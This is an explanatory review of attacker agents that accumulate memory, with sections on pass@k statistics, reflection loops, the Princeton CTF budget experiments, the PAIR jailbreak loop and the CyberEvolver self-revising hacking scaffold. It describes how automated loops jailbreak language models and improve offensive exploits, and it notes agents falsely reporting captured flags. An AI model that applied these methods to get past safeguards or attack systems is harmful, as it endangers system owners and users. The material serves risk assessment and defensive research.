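# Attacker agents that accumulate memory and improve their exploits over time

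## What it means for an attacking agent to learn

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and chooses again. Security researchers build agents that attack computer systems or other language models to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. When authorized, this is called red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers also use AI in their cyber operations. Some attacking agents record what they tried and use that record to improve later attempts, so a defense that stops an agent at first may fail after repeated attacks.

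An agent's scaffold is everything around the model that shapes the agent: its instructions, tools, memory and workflow. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that many products that look like a single model are a model plus a scaffold. An attacker who cannot retrain a model can still rewrite the scaffold. An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task. It ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of its budget of steps, time or money.

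An attacking agent learns when its chance of success per attempt rises from one episode to the next because of something it kept. An agent that forgets everything between episodes can still succeed by trying often. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, pass@10 is about 65%, although the tenth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. Any claim that memory helps an attacker therefore needs a comparison with the same number of retries without memory.

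### The tasks

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of task. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides a malicious instruction in material an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, to try to divert the agent from its user's task. For both, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack works. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed, since the agent in the example above scores 10% with one try and 65% with ten.

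The other two kinds involve ordinary computer systems. Capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) are security puzzles in which the player has to break or work around some protection to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. They began as training and competition for people, and their difficulty varies widely. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers' computing budgets using collections of CTFs, including one from a contest for high-school students and another from New York University's annual competition. A penetration test is closer to real work. It is an authorized, simulated attack on a computer system, often by testers who know nothing about its internals at the start. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual price of a thorough test at $2,500 to $50,000, and most last no more than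 a week, which explains much of the commercial interest in automating them.

### Three places to keep a lesson

A hypothetical agent solves seating puzzles. It gets six guests, a list of clues, and a program that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" when the agent submits a plan. In its first episode, the agent takes the clue that Ana sits next to Ben to mean that she sits on his right. Twenty steps later, it finds that two clues contradict each other. It goes back and realizes that "next to" covers both sides, but by then it has used up its steps and the episode ends in failure.

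During that episode, the lesson was in the context, the text available to the model, made up of its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. This let the agent correct itself midway. But the context ends with the episode. If the scaffold saves nothing, the agent starts the second episode, with a new puzzle about a row of theatre seats, without the lesson and is as likely as before to misread the clue.

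Now suppose that the scaffold has the agent write down what went wrong before the first episode ends. The agent saves a one-line note that "next to" means either side and that it should test both before ruling out a seat. When the second episode begins, the scaffold copies this note into the new context, and the agent tests both sides from the first step. The note is persistent memory, which is information that an agent saves in one episode and can read in a later one, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns its input into output). A saved note affects the agent only through the context, so it has no effect if the scaffold fails to retrieve it and may do harm if the scaffold retrieves it for the wrong puzzle.

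The third place a lesson can be stored is the model's weights. The agent's owner could collect the records of many episodes, pick out those that ended in "correct", and train the model further on them. If the training worked, the agent would test both sides in the second episode without reading a note, and nobody could find the lesson by opening a file.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, rates memory outside the model as the easiest to inspect, correct and delete, and memory in the weights as the hardest. An attacker who keeps memory in a text file can also use it with a model he only rents and hand it to another agent in seconds, but an investigator can read it too. The survey distinguishes memory from a long context. A longer context lets a model take in more text at once, whereas memory requires decisions about what to store, when to update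 it, how to settle conflicts between entries and what to throw away.

A self-improving system can store what it learns in external memory, in the model's weights, or in both. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 such systems by where the change happens. Six change only external memory, two change only the weights, and five change both. The paper's own system moves experience from memory into weights. It trains a small add-on to the model on stored records, then compares the trained model without its notes to the original model with them on held-out test items. The system drops the notes for a skill only if the trained model does about as well and clears a minimum score. Some skills fail this check and keep their notes, so training on an experience doesn't guarantee that the model has absorbed it.

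*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses finer categories, separating changes to the model, the context, the tools and the architecture. An agent that saves a new tool or a revised workflow for its next episode stores what it learned outside its weights, so it is simplest to count that as persistent memory too.

### From reflections to playbooks

Researchers first developed these methods outside security, on household simulations, games and office software. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, argues that learning from experience became a coherent research direction only in the second half of 2025, but two systems from 2023 already had the main parts.

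The first, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), divided the work among an actor that attempted the task, an evaluator that scored the attempt, and a self-reflection model that wrote a short account of what went wrong. The actor read that account on its next trial. A cycle in which an agent analyses a failed attempt and uses the analysis in the next one is called a reflection loop. The memory usually held only one to three reflections because models of the time could not take in much text.

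Shinn and colleagues tested the method on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. Over 12 rounds of trials, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. Both agents got fresh starts, so this was a fair test of whether the reflections helped. In a separate question-answering experiment, written reflections added 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its most recent attempt, which suggests that analyzing the attempt helped more than the raw record alone.

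Reflexion's notes help with the task at hand, while Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, carries skills to new tasks. It has the model GPT-4 write small programs for jobs such as crafting a tool, run them, and repair them using the game's error messages. Voyager adds a program to its skill library only after a second instance of GPT-4 confirms that the job is done, and files it under a description of what it does. For each new job, the agent looks up the five most relevant programs and can build on them.

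To test whether the skills carried over, Wang and colleagues emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With its skill library, it succeeded in all 12 runs, after an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting depending on the task. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 but needed 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly made it faster. The library raised the success rate more for AutoGPT, a weaker general-purpose agent, which failed all 12 runs by itself and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. The samples are very small, but the results show that one agent's stored experience can help another.

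*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores advice, which is more general than a program. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. The agent retrieves the entries closest to its new task, attempts the task, then extracts new entries from the attempt and adds them to the store. When an attacker builds a store of general approaches from past attempts and retrieves them for new targets, that store is a strategy library.

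On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and the other two models tested gained 7.2 and 4.6 points. Ouyang and colleagues also compared memory with repetition on the shopping tasks. Taking the best of five attempts without memory raised the success rate from 39.0% to 42.2%. A single attempt with ReasoningBank reached 49.7%, and the best of five reached 55.1% with a version that also compares the attempts with one another. Recording failures helped, since a memory built from successes alone gave 46.5%. But an older method that stores successful routines got worse when Ouyang and colleagues added failures to it, so the benefit depends on how the agent processes them.

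*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), addresses a problem that appears once the notes grow long. Zhang and colleagues observed a model that rewrote all its notes after every step. At one step the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

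ACE avoids this by never rewriting its whole playbook. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns them into short entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it was helpful or misleading. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, file and similar applications, the playbook raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector could see the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only the results of running the agent's code.

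*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later framework that revises both the notes and the procedure for writing them. It reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

An agent appears able to learn from feedback that is only roughly reliable, but without such feedback it may fill its memory with errors and then follow them. ReasoningBank had no access to correct answers and relied on a language model to judge each attempt. That judge was right 72.7% of the time, and in simulations the results barely changed as its accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. ACE did less well when it had to learn from financial documents as it went, with neither correct answers nor program results as feedback. Its accuracy at labelling entries fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, though it still improved on a second financial test.

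### Why security suits this kind of learning

Security tasks often have a good verifier, a check that reliably shows whether an attempt succeeded. An agent can check whether a recovered flag matches, whether a decrypted message is readable, or whether it has gained administrator rights. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of hacking agents that revise their own scaffolds, contrasts this with ordinary programming, where a change can pass every test and still break something else.

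Successful exploits can also make money. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year, and software companies pay bounties to researchers who report flaws. An attacker can therefore justify using a lot of computing power for practice. Fan and colleagues add that a single confirmed exploit can earn a bounty, regardless of how earlier attempts went.

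An agent's own report of success does not reliably verify that it succeeded. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems on a common set of challenges, eight reported an incorrect flag at least once, usually because they mistook a similar-looking string for the real one. Stronger models did not fix this. An agent that stored such an episode as a success would learn a mistake. Success is also harder to verify in jailbreaking than in CTFs, because whether an answer is truly harmful, and not just harmful in tone, is partly a matter of judgment.

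A verifier also indicates only whether an attempt worked. The reason for a failure can be hard to find because secure systems reveal little. Fan and colleagues describe failed exploits that produce a dropped connection or no response at all. An agent reflecting on such a failure has to guess at the cause.

Lessons from one target may not help on another. Fan and colleagues argue that hacking targets differ more than programming tasks do, which makes practice on the target itself more useful than general experience. ACE's mixed results on hacking tasks give this argument some support. Peng and colleagues saw a related problem with reference material. When they removed the external knowledge base from six penetration-testing systems, three scored markedly higher, with one rising from 42 to 57. This was mainly because the retrieved material had not fit the target and had led the agent to pursue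 the wrong weakness. The knowledge bases were not the agents' own notes, but agents retrieve their notes in the same kind of way, so those notes could mislead them too.

### Targets that reset and targets that do not

Reflexion's improvement on household tasks depended entirely on a fresh start after each failure. Some security targets allow this. An attacker with a copy of a program can take it apart on his own machine as often as he likes, and one with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can keep guessing what they are. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can return it to its initial condition or has many identical copies of it.

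A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the address that sent a suspicious request. Even without a lock or block, the defender's logs record each attempt, and someone may read them. Wei and colleagues allow their modeled attacker only one attempt at a stateful target, so k is 1 in the formula for repeated attempts and the chance of success is p. The attacker can't improve that chance by retrying and has to raise p before the attempt.

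An attacker can improve an agent before the attack by practising elsewhere. Wei and colleagues distinguish the computing power used during the attack from that used beforehand to improve the agent, for instance on a replica of the target built from what the attacker could observe of it. A stateful target shifts the effort towards preparation. The agent can still learn within the single episode, but anything in its persistent memory or weights must come from replicas or other targets, and its usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the real one.

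Assuming that an attacker gets only one attempt is a simplification that probably favors the defender. Lockouts expire, attackers change addresses, and many organizations run the same software, so an attacker may be able to use what it learned from a blocked attempt at one company against the next. Chatbots are a mixed case. The model itself is close to non-stateful, since a new conversation usually gives the attacker a clean start, but the company that runs it can watch for repeated abuse and close the account.

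Locking an account does not fix the weakness that the attacker exploited. A defense is static if its filter, software or model stays the same while the attacker learns from it, so the agent's saved notes about it remain true. A patch or a retrained model can make those notes obsolete. A defense's update cadence is how often the defender makes such changes and how soon after a new attack appears.

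## How much comes from simply trying again

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires a value for p, which nobody knows in advance. Evaluators estimate pass@k from finished runs instead. They run the agent n times on a task, each time from a fresh start, and count the c runs that succeed. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

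Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, so its pass@1 is 0.25. Of the 495 ways to choose four of the 12 runs, 126 contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. The simpler formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, or about 0.68, and with so few runs its estimates are too low on average. The first method is unreliable when k is close to the number of runs. Any ten of these 12 runs include at least one success, so pass@10 is exactly 1, although ten new attempts could all fail.

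The estimator also assumes the runs are independent, so it can't be used for an agent that learns between attempts. Researchers instead have to run the whole sequence and count the tasks the agent has solved by attempt k.

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many tasks, and treating that average as a single success probability p for every task can give badly wrong answers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, four independent attempts would have solved 96%. Instead, after three more attempts, it had still not solved about 70% of the tasks it failed at first. Retries help mainly on tasks where the agent already has a fair chance. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first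 attempt and 99.2% within four, which leaves almost no room for memory to improve the score on that benchmark.

### The Princeton experiments

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, compared repetition with four other ways an attacker could use computing power. Some of the earlier risk assessments they list repeated tasks, allowing between 3 and 30 attempts, but none let the agent revise its instructions, train on its successes or redesign its workflow. Their agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with downloadable weights. It had no help from people or a stronger model, so any gain had to come from its own attempts and the verifier's answers.

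Wei and colleagues used three collections of CTFs. NYU CTF has 200 test challenges from New York University's competition, Cybench has 40 from four other competitions, and InterCode CTF has 100 from a contest for high-school students. They dropped ten InterCode challenges that were impossible for the agent to solve, mostly because they relied on servers that no longer ran. They split the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

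The agent solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks in a single run of up to 20 rounds, where each round is one action and its result. It solved 81% at least once in ten independent runs. On average, the second run solved 3.6 more of the 36 tasks and the tenth only 0.3 more, because the tasks left by then were mostly ones the agent could rarely solve.

Wei and colleagues describe this pattern with a curve from earlier research on repeated attempts, R ≈ exp(a·k^(−b)), where R is the success rate averaged over tasks and k is the number of attempts. The constant a is negative and sets the success rate on the first attempt, exp(a), while b determines how fast the rate climbs towards 100%. They describe both constants as negative, but b has to be positive, or the success rate would fall with every extra attempt. With a ≈ −0.54 and b ≈ 0.40, the curve matches the InterCode results at one and ten attempts.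 It also gives 75% for five attempts, which is what the agent achieved.

The agent did far worse on the harder benchmarks. A single run solved fewer than three of the 40 Cybench tasks and six or seven of the 200 NYU tasks.

Letting each attempt run longer had mixed results. When Wei and colleagues tripled the limit from 10 to 30 rounds, the agent solved 20.9 of the 36 InterCode tasks per run, up from 17.3. On Cybench, it solved only 2.5 of 40, up from 2.0. The agent often got stuck. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, it repeated the same output from the fifth round to the end. Longer runs also produced more replies in a format the scaffold could not read.

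Another method was a simple reflection loop. After each failure, the model read the record of that attempt along with its own earlier advice, and added new advice to the task description for the next attempt. This cost only one extra call to the model each time. Wei and colleagues concluded that it beat plain repetition and posed the highest risk of the five methods. Their counts of unsolved tasks show a small advantage:

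| Attempts | Unsolved with plain repetition (of 36) | Unsolved with revised instructions (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The gap was widest at five attempts, when it was still less than one task. Wei and colleagues also report that failures fell by 58.6% with revision and by 53.6% without it, but this comparison overstates the benefit of revision. The two series come from different batches of runs, and the one with revision had more failures even before the model had revised anything. On these numbers, nearly all the improvement over a single attempt came from trying again, and the written advice added a little. Fan and colleagues' CyberEvolver tests a more ambitious form of revision, in which the agent revises its whole scaffold.

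In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of security work on real software, agents that had failed a task received a summary of the failed run and specific feedback before a fresh attempt. Success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. How much of that gain is learning depends on how many tasks the agents would have solved on a second attempt without feedback. In the Princeton experiments, agents given a plain second attempt solved nearly a quarter of the tasks they had failed on the first.

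The remaining two methods are applied before the attack. In one, Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful runs on the practice tasks and trained the model further on them. They report that a lightly trained version beat the original on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. A version trained for twice as long did better on a single attempt at the practice tasks but worse when it had many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar for retrying to help as much. A separate count of failures on the test tasks also rose slightly, from 16.2 before training to 16.8 after the lighter training and 16.6 after the longer training, which weakens the case for a benefit on new tasks.

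In the other method, the model proposed new workflows for the agent, tried them on the practice tasks, and used the scores to propose more. Failures per run on the test tasks fell from 16.2 to 13.2 with a workflow from the second round of proposals. A workflow from the ninth round did no better, at 13.4. Wei and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to weak feedback, because the model can learn little about which change helped from a single noisy success rate.

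### What a small budget buys

To compare the methods fairly, Wei and colleagues set a budget of eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor. The budget came to less than $36 and allowed up to 33 plain attempts or 15 attempts with revised instructions. On targets that the attacker can reset, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40%, from a baseline of 0.58 to at least 0.81. Ten plain repetitions reached about the same level.

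The same money buys much less on a stateful target, where the attacker cannot retry. Extending runs past 40 rounds did not help. Collecting practice runs, training the model on them and testing the result took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours. Each new workflow took about two hours to generate and test. An attacker also has to build the practice tasks, which the benchmark supplied in the experiments.

This disadvantage depends on the small budget. An attacker can prepare an agent once and then use the improved agent on many targets, whereas a reflection about one puzzle may be useless on the next. The experiments don't show how much a much larger preparation budget would help.

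Wei and colleagues recommend that risk assessors increase the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving, and that they show they have done so. That point has moved a long way with newer models.

### Larger budgets and newer models

Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, so its success rates don't show what agents can do now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

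The effect of a larger budget has also changed. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, counting both what the agent reads and what it writes. Older models often stopped making progress before they used up their tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint international test, describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A much higher limit made almost no difference.

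Models released since November 2025 gain more from larger token budgets than older models do. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the testing company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from one million to two million. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only once the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

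AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) offers an explanation for the steady climb. The number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task takes millions, so raising the token limit lets agents complete longer tasks. For frontier models, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the cyber tasks they complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14.

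A tight token limit can make an unfinished attempt look like a lack of ability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. It fell short on the sixth, but solved that every time too when AISI removed the limit. This effect can mislead studies of memory, because saved notes that only help an agent find the answer sooner, as Voyager's skill library mostly did in Minecraft, will seem to give it a new skill under a tight limit.

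Laboratories' own tests also show that the time allowed affects how models compare. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, noted that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to its Mythos 5 on exploit-writing tests with a two-hour limit but fell behind when both had six hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 measured how much stopping early lowered the model's score. The test, ExploitBench, divides the work of exploiting a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 steps. The model completed 11.80 steps on average when it chose when to stop. When the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped short, it completed 12.61 within the same limit on turns, with no memory of earlier episodes and no new information about the target.

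### When to start again

A large token budget allows one long attempt or several short ones. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has found out, but it can also pursue a bad idea for hours. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, devised a way to tell when an agent's own history stops being more useful than a fresh start. They used 14 programming and machine learning problems, none about security, in which every submission receives a numerical score.

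The baseline is independent repetition. If an agent makes n independent attempts in one group and m in another, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first group contains the best one with probability n/(n + m), and its odds of winning are n to m. On the Elo scale, a tenfold increase in the odds of winning equals 400 points, so ten times as many independent attempts are worth 400 points on any task. An agent that gains more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens is benefiting from its history in a way that fresh starts would not provide.

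Liu and colleagues ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens per session. Several beat the 400-point line early in a session, but in the combined results all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. The best human contestants on the same kind of problem kept improving for days. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions scored 264 points more than using them in one long session and 355 points more than splitting them across ten short ones. Presumably the short sessions ended before the agent could use what it had learned, and the long session continued well after that learning had stopped helping.

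Hacking tasks usually end in success or failure with no score in between, so this method doesn't carry over directly, but a similar trade-off exists. On difficult cyber tasks, AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It fell at first as they raised the budget for each attempt, because more attempts reached the goal. Beyond a certain point it rose again, as they had expected, because extra tokens then mainly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A memory that carried the useful findings of a failed run into a fresh one would, in principle, avoid both stopping attempts too early and prolonging failed ones. To show that it does, a study would have to compare it with the best division of the same tokens into separate attempts, since a single long run may be easy to beat.

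### Reading a score

Published scores often leave out the information needed for such a comparison. *CT0* (2026), which describes a security model, argues that a score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. It also objects to charts that compare one model's best result from many attempts with another's result from a single attempt. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios and succeeded at least once on nine of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Comparing that 27% with Astra's nine out of ten would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

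More spending helps with some security work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examined how results changed with cost on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work. Success on Cybench rose with the money and tokens spent on each task. On BOTS v1, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results, and one of the cheaper configurations scored best. One likely reason is how well an agent can check its own work. AISI suggests that more computing power helps most when an agent can do this, for example by testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. If so, attackers may gain more from repeated attempts than defenders do.

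The price of an attempt also depends on the model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if DeepSeek has some chance of succeeding. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Anthropic's older and weaker Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with plenty of its budget left.

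Stronger models do finish the simulation, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10 in AISI's May results. Using the pass@k estimator, the earlier version would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. That estimate is probably too high for a monitored network, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

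## Learning from failed attempts on a single target

In a reflection loop, an agent makes an attempt, records it, diagnoses the failure, revises its notes or scaffold, and tries again. Most security agents already do something similar within a single episode. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes penetration-testing agents that try a command, read the result and adjust the next step. Learning from failures on a single target should be the easiest kind of learning to get right, because each lesson only has to help with the problem it came from.

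### How the loop goes wrong

A failed attempt may produce little to learn from, for example when an agent keeps repeating a failed command and fills its record with the same error message. The scaffold also usually has to condense a long attempt before a model can diagnose it, and the summary may leave out the detail that mattered, such as the exact wording of a command.

Diagnosis is hard because the same feedback often fits several causes. Suppose an agent sends a request to a server and the connection drops. A filter may have blocked the request, the agent may have formatted it wrongly, or the service may have crashed. If the agent blames a filter that does not exist, it will spend the next attempt trying to get around it. When that fails too, the agent may conclude that the filter is stricter than it thought and waste a third attempt on it. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad revision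 if the agent turns a finding about one situation into a general rule.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured how often this happens outside security. Their agents worked on household, shopping and other tool-use tasks and could learn only from their failures, without being told whether an attempt had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues then read the lessons the agents had saved. Depending on the model, the memory system and the tasks, between 25% and 53% of the lessons they reviewed missed the real cause of a failure or invented one. Between 20% and 44% recorded a harmful action as good practice, for example an exhaustive search that used up the agent's budget. Others dropped a necessary condition. For example, one agent learned to go back before starting a new search, but saved this as a rule to always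 go back from a results page.

Hacking agents usually have an advantage in learning from failed attempts because they have a verifier. When Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a verifier's feedback, the agents understood their failures better. But an agent that receives only a pass or fail still has to guess the cause.

### PAIR, an early loop for jailbreaking

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, one of the early automated loops of this kind, in which one language model attacks another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third program judges whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker gets the prompt, answer and verdict back, assesses its progress and writes a new prompt. The attacker can read the whole history of its attempts, but the target sees only the current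 prompt.

PAIR's attacker starts every test case with an empty history. It has no persistent memory, so it loses whatever it worked out about a target on one harmful request when it starts on the next.

With up to 90 queries for each of 100 harmful requests, PAIR had an attack success rate of 88% against Vicuna, an open-weight model with little safety training, and 48% against GPT-4. It reached only 4% against Llama 2 and never succeeded against Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the distribution of PAIR's successes is still informative. They came most often on the first or second query of a conversation, and the first query can't have benefited from feedback. Further queries helped less and less, and conversations of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore ran many short conversations in parallel, so a good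 part of PAIR's success probably came from starting new conversations.

The judge also introduced errors. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 examples. They chose one that wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless answers but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. This cautious choice keeps the reported success rate from being inflated, but it hampers the loop because each miss sends the attacker back to revise a prompt that had already worked. A later system, *JailbreakSkill* (2026), pools failures from many cases before diagnosing them, so that no single attempt has too much influence.

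### How CyberEvolver revises itself

CyberEvolver, which Fan and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the loop to hacking. It can change almost anything in the agent's scaffold, whereas the reflection loop that Wei and colleagues tested only added advice to the task description. CyberEvolver works on one target at a time and does not change the model's weights.

It begins with a deliberately simple agent that can run commands, and divides the scaffold into four parts:

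- **Strategy:** how the agent forms ideas about the target, tests them and plans ahead.
- **Environment interface:** rules for using the command line without avoidable errors.
- **Perception:** how the scaffold filters the output of each command and presents it to the model.
- **Domain knowledge:** playbooks on particular kinds of weakness, which the agent opens when it needs them.

The division helps because different failures need different fixes. An agent may know the right technique but miss the evidence for it in a lot of unreadable output. Another playbook would not help that agent, but better filtering of the output might.

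After a failed attempt, a model shortens the record but copies commands and important findings exactly. It then writes a diagnosis that ranks the agent's weaknesses and separates facts supported by the record from guesses. For each weakness, it lists a likely cause, something the agent could have done instead, and competing explanations with the evidence that would rule them out. For example, if a dropped connection has three plausible causes, the next revisions can cover more than one.

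The diagnosis ends with a score from 0 to 100 for how close the attempt came to success. The score is a language model's estimate, so it can be wrong. Fan and colleagues use it only to rank agents of the same generation and ignore how far apart the scores are.

CyberEvolver makes several revised copies of the best agents, lets each copy attempt the target, and repeats this with the most promising ones. If an edit breaks the agent's code, the system undoes it. Keeping several variants limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, since a variant based on it will probably score badly and be dropped while others continue. If the system kept only one variant, every later revision would build on the mistake. The process stops when any variant solves the target or after at most 16 attempts.

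### Sixteen attempts with and without revision

Fan and colleagues tested four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B) on three benchmark suites. They used 192 challenges from NYU CTF, leaving out eight that would not run. AutoPenBench has 33 penetration-testing exercises, 11 of them based on publicly known vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with serious real vulnerabilities. Fan and colleagues used both its one-day setting, where the agent gets a description of the vulnerability, and its zero-day setting, where the agent has to find the vulnerability itself.

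For comparison, the same simple agent made 16 independent attempts at each target without any revision. These are the average success rates over the four models, rounded to whole percentages:

| Benchmark | Unchanged, 1 attempt | Unchanged, 4 attempts | Unchanged, 16 attempts | Revising, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench | 32% | 44% | 45% | 66% |
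| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 15% | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 19% | 27% | 31% | 38% |

The unchanged agent gained only 1.4 percentage points on average between its fourth and sixteenth attempts. With 16 attempts each, the revising agent solved 13.6 percentage points more than the unchanged agent, and it did better in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was with Qwen3-235B on AutoPenBench, where solved exercises rose from 8 to 21 out of 33.

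Some of the smaller gains amount to very few targets. For example, a five-point increase on CVE-Bench is two applications. For five of the 16 combinations, the paper's appendix lists one fewer solved target than the main results. Using the appendix figures would lower the average gain to about 12.8 points, which does not change the conclusion.

CyberEvolver used 17.5% fewer tokens on average than the 16 plain attempts. Both agents stopped once they solved a target, so part of the saving comes from CyberEvolver's higher success rate. On NYU CTF, however, two of the four models used slightly more tokens with revision than without.

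### Learning, luck or variety

Luck is a poor explanation for these results. Both agents used the same models and had the same number of chances at each target, but the unchanged agent's success rate levelled off after about four attempts, while the revising agent's kept rising in later generations. If the revising agent had benefited only from repeated tries, its success rate should have levelled off at about the same point.

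On one NYU challenge, for example, which only 4.1% of 1,096 teams solved in the original competition, the first version of the agent missed the important clue and used its whole budget on an approach that could not work. A third-generation version recognized the clue and solved the challenge in 18 steps.

Variety among the scaffolds is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sixteen attempts with different scaffolds may reach more targets than 16 attempts with the same one, even if the differences have nothing to do with earlier failures. The revisions differed from one another in substance, and most changed the playbooks. About 70% of the playbook changes created a new playbook, and fewer than 1% deleted one. A model can write a useful playbook from its general knowledge without learning much from the failed attempt.

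Fan and colleagues tested the three main parts of the design by removing each in turn. The full system solved 37.5% of the targets in this test, and the results fell as follows:

- 27.5% without the division into four parts
- 30.0% with a single line of descent instead of several variants
- 32.5% without the structured diagnosis

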